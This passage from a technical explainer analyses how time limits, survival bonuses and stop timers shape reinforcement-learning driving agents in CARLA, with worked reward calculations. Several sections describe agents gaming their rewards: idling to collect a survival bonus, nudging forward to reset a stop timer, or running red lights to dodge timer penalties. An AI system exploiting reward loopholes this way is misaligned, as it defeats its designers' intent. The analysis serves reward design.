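Bootstrapping is still the right treatment when the task has no deadline. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping at the limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* calls this the "infinite bootstrap" trick. Bootstrapping counts reward beyond the time limit for driving as well as for parking, so on the endless road, perfect driving has a value of 15 and parking a value of 10. It therefore keeps the reward's ranking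 of the two, even when that ranking favors parking.

### An agent that cannot see the clock

An agent that can't observe the time left has to respond to a situation in the same way whether a minute or a second remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two states. The agent can wait and get no reward, or jump and gain 1 point, but jumping leads to a trap that loses 1 point at every further step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent can learn this if it observes the time left, but otherwise its best fixed choice is never to jump.

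A car one step from its destination has the same problem. In the earlier example with an arrival reward of 5 and 100 steps left, finishing on the last step was worth about 8.2. If the car cannot see the clock, finishing at once is worth 5.15 and never finishing is worth 6.3. It can also decide at random at each step whether to finish. The best random policy finishes with a probability of about 0.9 per cent at each step. That is worth about 6.55, and the car reaches its destination in only about 60 per cent of episodes.

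Pardo and colleagues also built a small driving task, in which a car is in a slow queue nine places from its exit. At each step, the car can stay in the queue, with a 50 per cent chance of moving up one place, or overtake, with an 80 per cent chance of moving up one place but a 10 per cent risk of a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit.

With unlimited time and no discounting, a patient car always reaches its goal, while one that overtakes at every step succeeds in about 35 per cent of cases. When the episode starts with nine steps left, the patient car succeeds in 0.2 per cent of cases and the overtaking car in 13 per cent. A PPO agent that was given the remaining time learned to adjust its overtaking to the time left. Without that information, PPO learned poorer strategies that varied with the random starting point of training.

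A survival bonus can also produce odd, unwanted behaviour when the agent can see how much time remains. If reaching the time limit on the endless road counts as a termination, the driver that crashes once in 300 steps earns the most reward by standing still until about 6.5 seconds before the limit and then driving. By then a crash loses so little future bonus that the progress reward is worth the risk.

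An agent that can't see the remaining time may still idle. Pardo and colleagues used PPO to train two hopper agents with the same survival bonus, a 300-step limit and no discounting. The agent that couldn't see the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. The one that could see it travelled forward and threw itself ahead just before the limit to gain distance. The researchers attribute the difference to contradictory training signals, because similar situations led to very different returns depending on the hidden time.

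A parked car with 100 steps left before a termination has 6.3 points of discounted bonus to come, and with one step left it has 0.1. A predictor that cannot distinguish these moments settles near the average, about 3.7. Rewards then seem better than expected early in the episode and worse late, whatever the car does. An agent often has clues to the time, such as the distance it has covered or a memory of earlier observations, and Pardo and colleagues suggest this is one reason many agents manage without being given the time.

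As a compromise, Jaeger and colleagues gave the clocks in CARLA only to the part of CaRL that predicts future reward, not to the policy, which can drive without them. The driving score fell from 42 to 41 and route completion rose from 93 to 94 per cent, both changes well within the variation between training runs. The test added five inputs at once, including the remaining length of the route, so it does not isolate the clocks' effect. That effect is plausibly small anyway, because at a discount factor of 0.99 a clock hardly affects the return until its last half minute.

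### Why a 90-second timer hardly deters stopping

CaRL's training in CARLA terminates an episode, without a penalty, when the car has not moved faster than 0.1 metres per second for more than 90 seconds. As with Roach's 90-second rule, a car that has just stopped is 900 steps from termination, so any loss there is discounted to 0.99^900, or about 0.0001, of its value. With a survival bonus of 0.1, the timer would reduce the idle return of 10 by about 0.001.

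A penalty could make up for the delay if it were large enough. To bring the idle return down to zero, it has to be

F = b × (1 / gamma^T − 1) / (1 − gamma)

| Timer | Weight of the penalty when the car stops | Penalty needed against a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.37 | 17.3 |
| 30 seconds | 0.05 | 194 |
| 90 seconds | 0.0001 | about 85,000 |

A ten-second timer needs a penalty of 17.3 points, which is larger than the crash penalty of 10 but still usable. For a beginner that crashes once in 50 steps, driving is worth about −1.7, so the penalty would have to exceed about 22 for driving to score higher than parking. A penalty of 85,000 would be unworkable because it would outweigh every other reward in the last few seconds before the timer ran out, yet barely matter when the car stopped.

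Raising the discount factor gives the end of the timer more weight, but it also increases the return from the bonus. At a gamma of 0.9989, an event 900 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its value. The idle return without a timer is then about 90 instead of 10, and the penalty needed is still about 155.

A long timer saves training time that would otherwise be spent on near-identical observations. If the car parked at the start of every drive in a run of 10 million steps, a 90-second timer would allow about 11,000 fresh starts, compared with about 2,800 under a 360-second episode limit alone. Each restart also gives the agent another chance to set off, in a different place and in different traffic.

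### The rules in use

In the original CARLA task, according to Knox and colleagues, the time limit is how long the shortest route would take at 10 km/h, or 360 seconds for one kilometre. The limit scales sensibly with the length of the route, and a car that takes the shortest route must average at least 10 km/h to arrive in time. This still leaves plenty of time for dawdling, since a car that could average 30 km/h has 240 seconds to spare on a one-kilometre route.

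*Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (2020) describes an agent that makes high-level choices and leaves the detailed motion to a planner. Knox and colleagues report that the agent has the same time limit and loses 50 points for running out of time, as it does for a crash. Toromanoff and colleagues set no time limit in training. They end an episode, with a 1-point penalty, when the car's speed is zero, unless it is waiting at a red light or behind an obstacle.

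| Rule | Ends a parked car's episode after | Distance in steps | Weight of that moment at gamma 0.99 | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA task, 1 km | 360 seconds | 3,600 | Practically 0 | Time limit |
| Hierarchical planner, 1 km | 360 seconds | About 360 | 0.03 | Failure, −50 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | At once, with exceptions | 1 | 0.99 | Termination, −1 |
| CaRL in CARLA | 90 seconds | 900 | 0.0001 | Termination, no penalty |
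| Rebuilt Think2Drive | 100 seconds | 1,000 | 0.00004 | Truncation |

A time limit's length in steps matters more than its length in seconds. The hierarchical agent makes about one decision per second, so its six-minute limit is discounted less than CaRL's 90-second limit. Zhu and colleagues limit episodes to 50 seconds, but at 30 steps per second that is 1,500 steps, so the end of the episode has a weight of about 0.0000003. Their penalty for standing still applies immediately and has far more influence.

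The penalty of 50 may be much too small for this reward. Knox and colleagues calculate a return of −3,711 for a car that never moves, almost entirely because it misses its desired speed of 60 km/h. But the agent can raise or lower the desired speed by a fixed percentage at a time, and if it can lower it to almost zero, that loss disappears. The reward also gives up to 7.5 points per second for keeping away from other vehicles and subtracts only about 1 point per second when the car covers no distance.

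An almost stationary car on an empty road would then collect 6.5 points per second, or 2,340 over the 360 seconds. The penalty reduces this to 2,290, while a successful drive at 60 km/h earns about 550. For driving to score higher, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,790 without discounting, or about 8,900 with a discount factor of 0.99. These figures are calculated from the published formula. A lower bound on the desired speed would prevent the problem.

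Toromanoff and colleagues' rule is by far the strongest in the table. A car that stops without an accepted reason immediately loses all its future reward, as it would in a crash. The rule can't apply literally from the first step, because a car starts at a speed near zero. Knox and colleagues assumed a ten-second delay in their calculations. If the program that detects obstacles misses one, stopping in time and hitting the obstacle both end the episode with a 1-point penalty, so the agent gains nothing by stopping.

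### When ending the episode makes stopping more attractive

This assumes that a parked car earns a positive reward. If it loses points at every step, a stop timer reduces its total penalty by ending the episode early. In the intersection task discussed earlier, a car that stays parked for the full 20 seconds loses 1 point, and driving scores higher if at least 83.5 per cent of crossings succeed.

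Suppose the designer adds a rule that ends the episode after five seconds of standing still. The parked car now loses only 0.25 points, and the necessary success rate rises to 90.4 per cent, so stopping becomes the better choice for more drivers, even though the rule was meant to discourage it. The designer could avoid this by subtracting the remaining time penalty, here 0.75 points, when the timer runs out.

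### Resetting the timer with a brief movement

CaRL's rule depends only on whether the car has exceeded 0.1 metres per second, so as worded, one brief movement restarts the 90 seconds. The same is true of the 100-second rule in the rebuilt Think2Drive. An agent with a survival bonus could therefore stand still and roll forward slightly before each limit expires. If each movement covered two centimetres, ten metres of clear road would allow 500 movements, enough to prolong the episode by more than 12 hours. This behaviour is a prediction from the wording of the rules. CaRL's own reward in CARLA gives the agent no reason to do it, because standing still earns nothing.

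The agent could reset the timer without learning to do so. PPO chooses actions partly at random during training, so a car that mostly brakes will sometimes move a little. If the car has an independent 1 in 200 chance of exceeding 0.1 metres per second at each step, the chance that it goes 900 steps without resetting the timer is about 1 per cent. The timer would then rarely end an episode, even though the car would look parked.

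Measuring progress along the route closes most of this gap. Knox and colleagues describe a racing agent whose episodes end when the car stops progressing. In a city, a designer might require 20 metres of progress per minute, an average of 1.2 km/h. The car that moves two centimetres at a time would fail within the first minute. A car could still creep along just above the minimum, so the rule also needs a time limit for the whole route. If there is a survival bonus, the learner has to treat reaching at least one of these two limits as a termination or a failure.

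### Red lights and queues

A timer short enough to influence the agent is also short enough to go off while a car is waiting lawfully. CaRL's CARLA reward subtracts 1 point and ends the episode when the car runs a red light. If a ten-second timer with the penalty of 17.3 points were added, a car waiting at a light that will stay red for 20 seconds would face a discounted loss of 6.3 points, compared with 1 point for running the light. The agent would learn to run red lights, or to roll forward every few seconds.

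The timer can exempt red lights, but the effect depends on whether a red light resets the timer or pauses it. Suppose the agent that waited through green lights faces a light that is green for 5 seconds and red for 20, both invented durations. If each red light resets a ten-second timer, the timer never gets past five seconds and the agent can wait forever. If the red light only pauses the timer, the two green phases add up, and the episode ends 30 seconds after the light first turned green. Pausing is better, although an ending 30 seconds away still carries a weight of only 0.05.

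Queues are harder because the program has to judge whether the vehicle ahead will move. Exempting any car behind an obstacle protects a car in a traffic jam, but also one that waits indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry. It could also prolong the standoffs that Sisask and colleagues observed, since each car is an obstacle to the other. A speed-based timer needs no exemption for moving queues, because the car restarts it whenever the queue advances, but an idling car can also reset the timer by moving.

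A 90-second limit is sensible for CaRL in CARLA. The reward already gives a parked car nothing, so the timer only has to end episodes in which the car is stuck, and most lawful waits are shorter than 90 seconds. A designer who keeps a survival bonus needs a much shorter timer, and therefore a reliable way to recognise red lights and queues.
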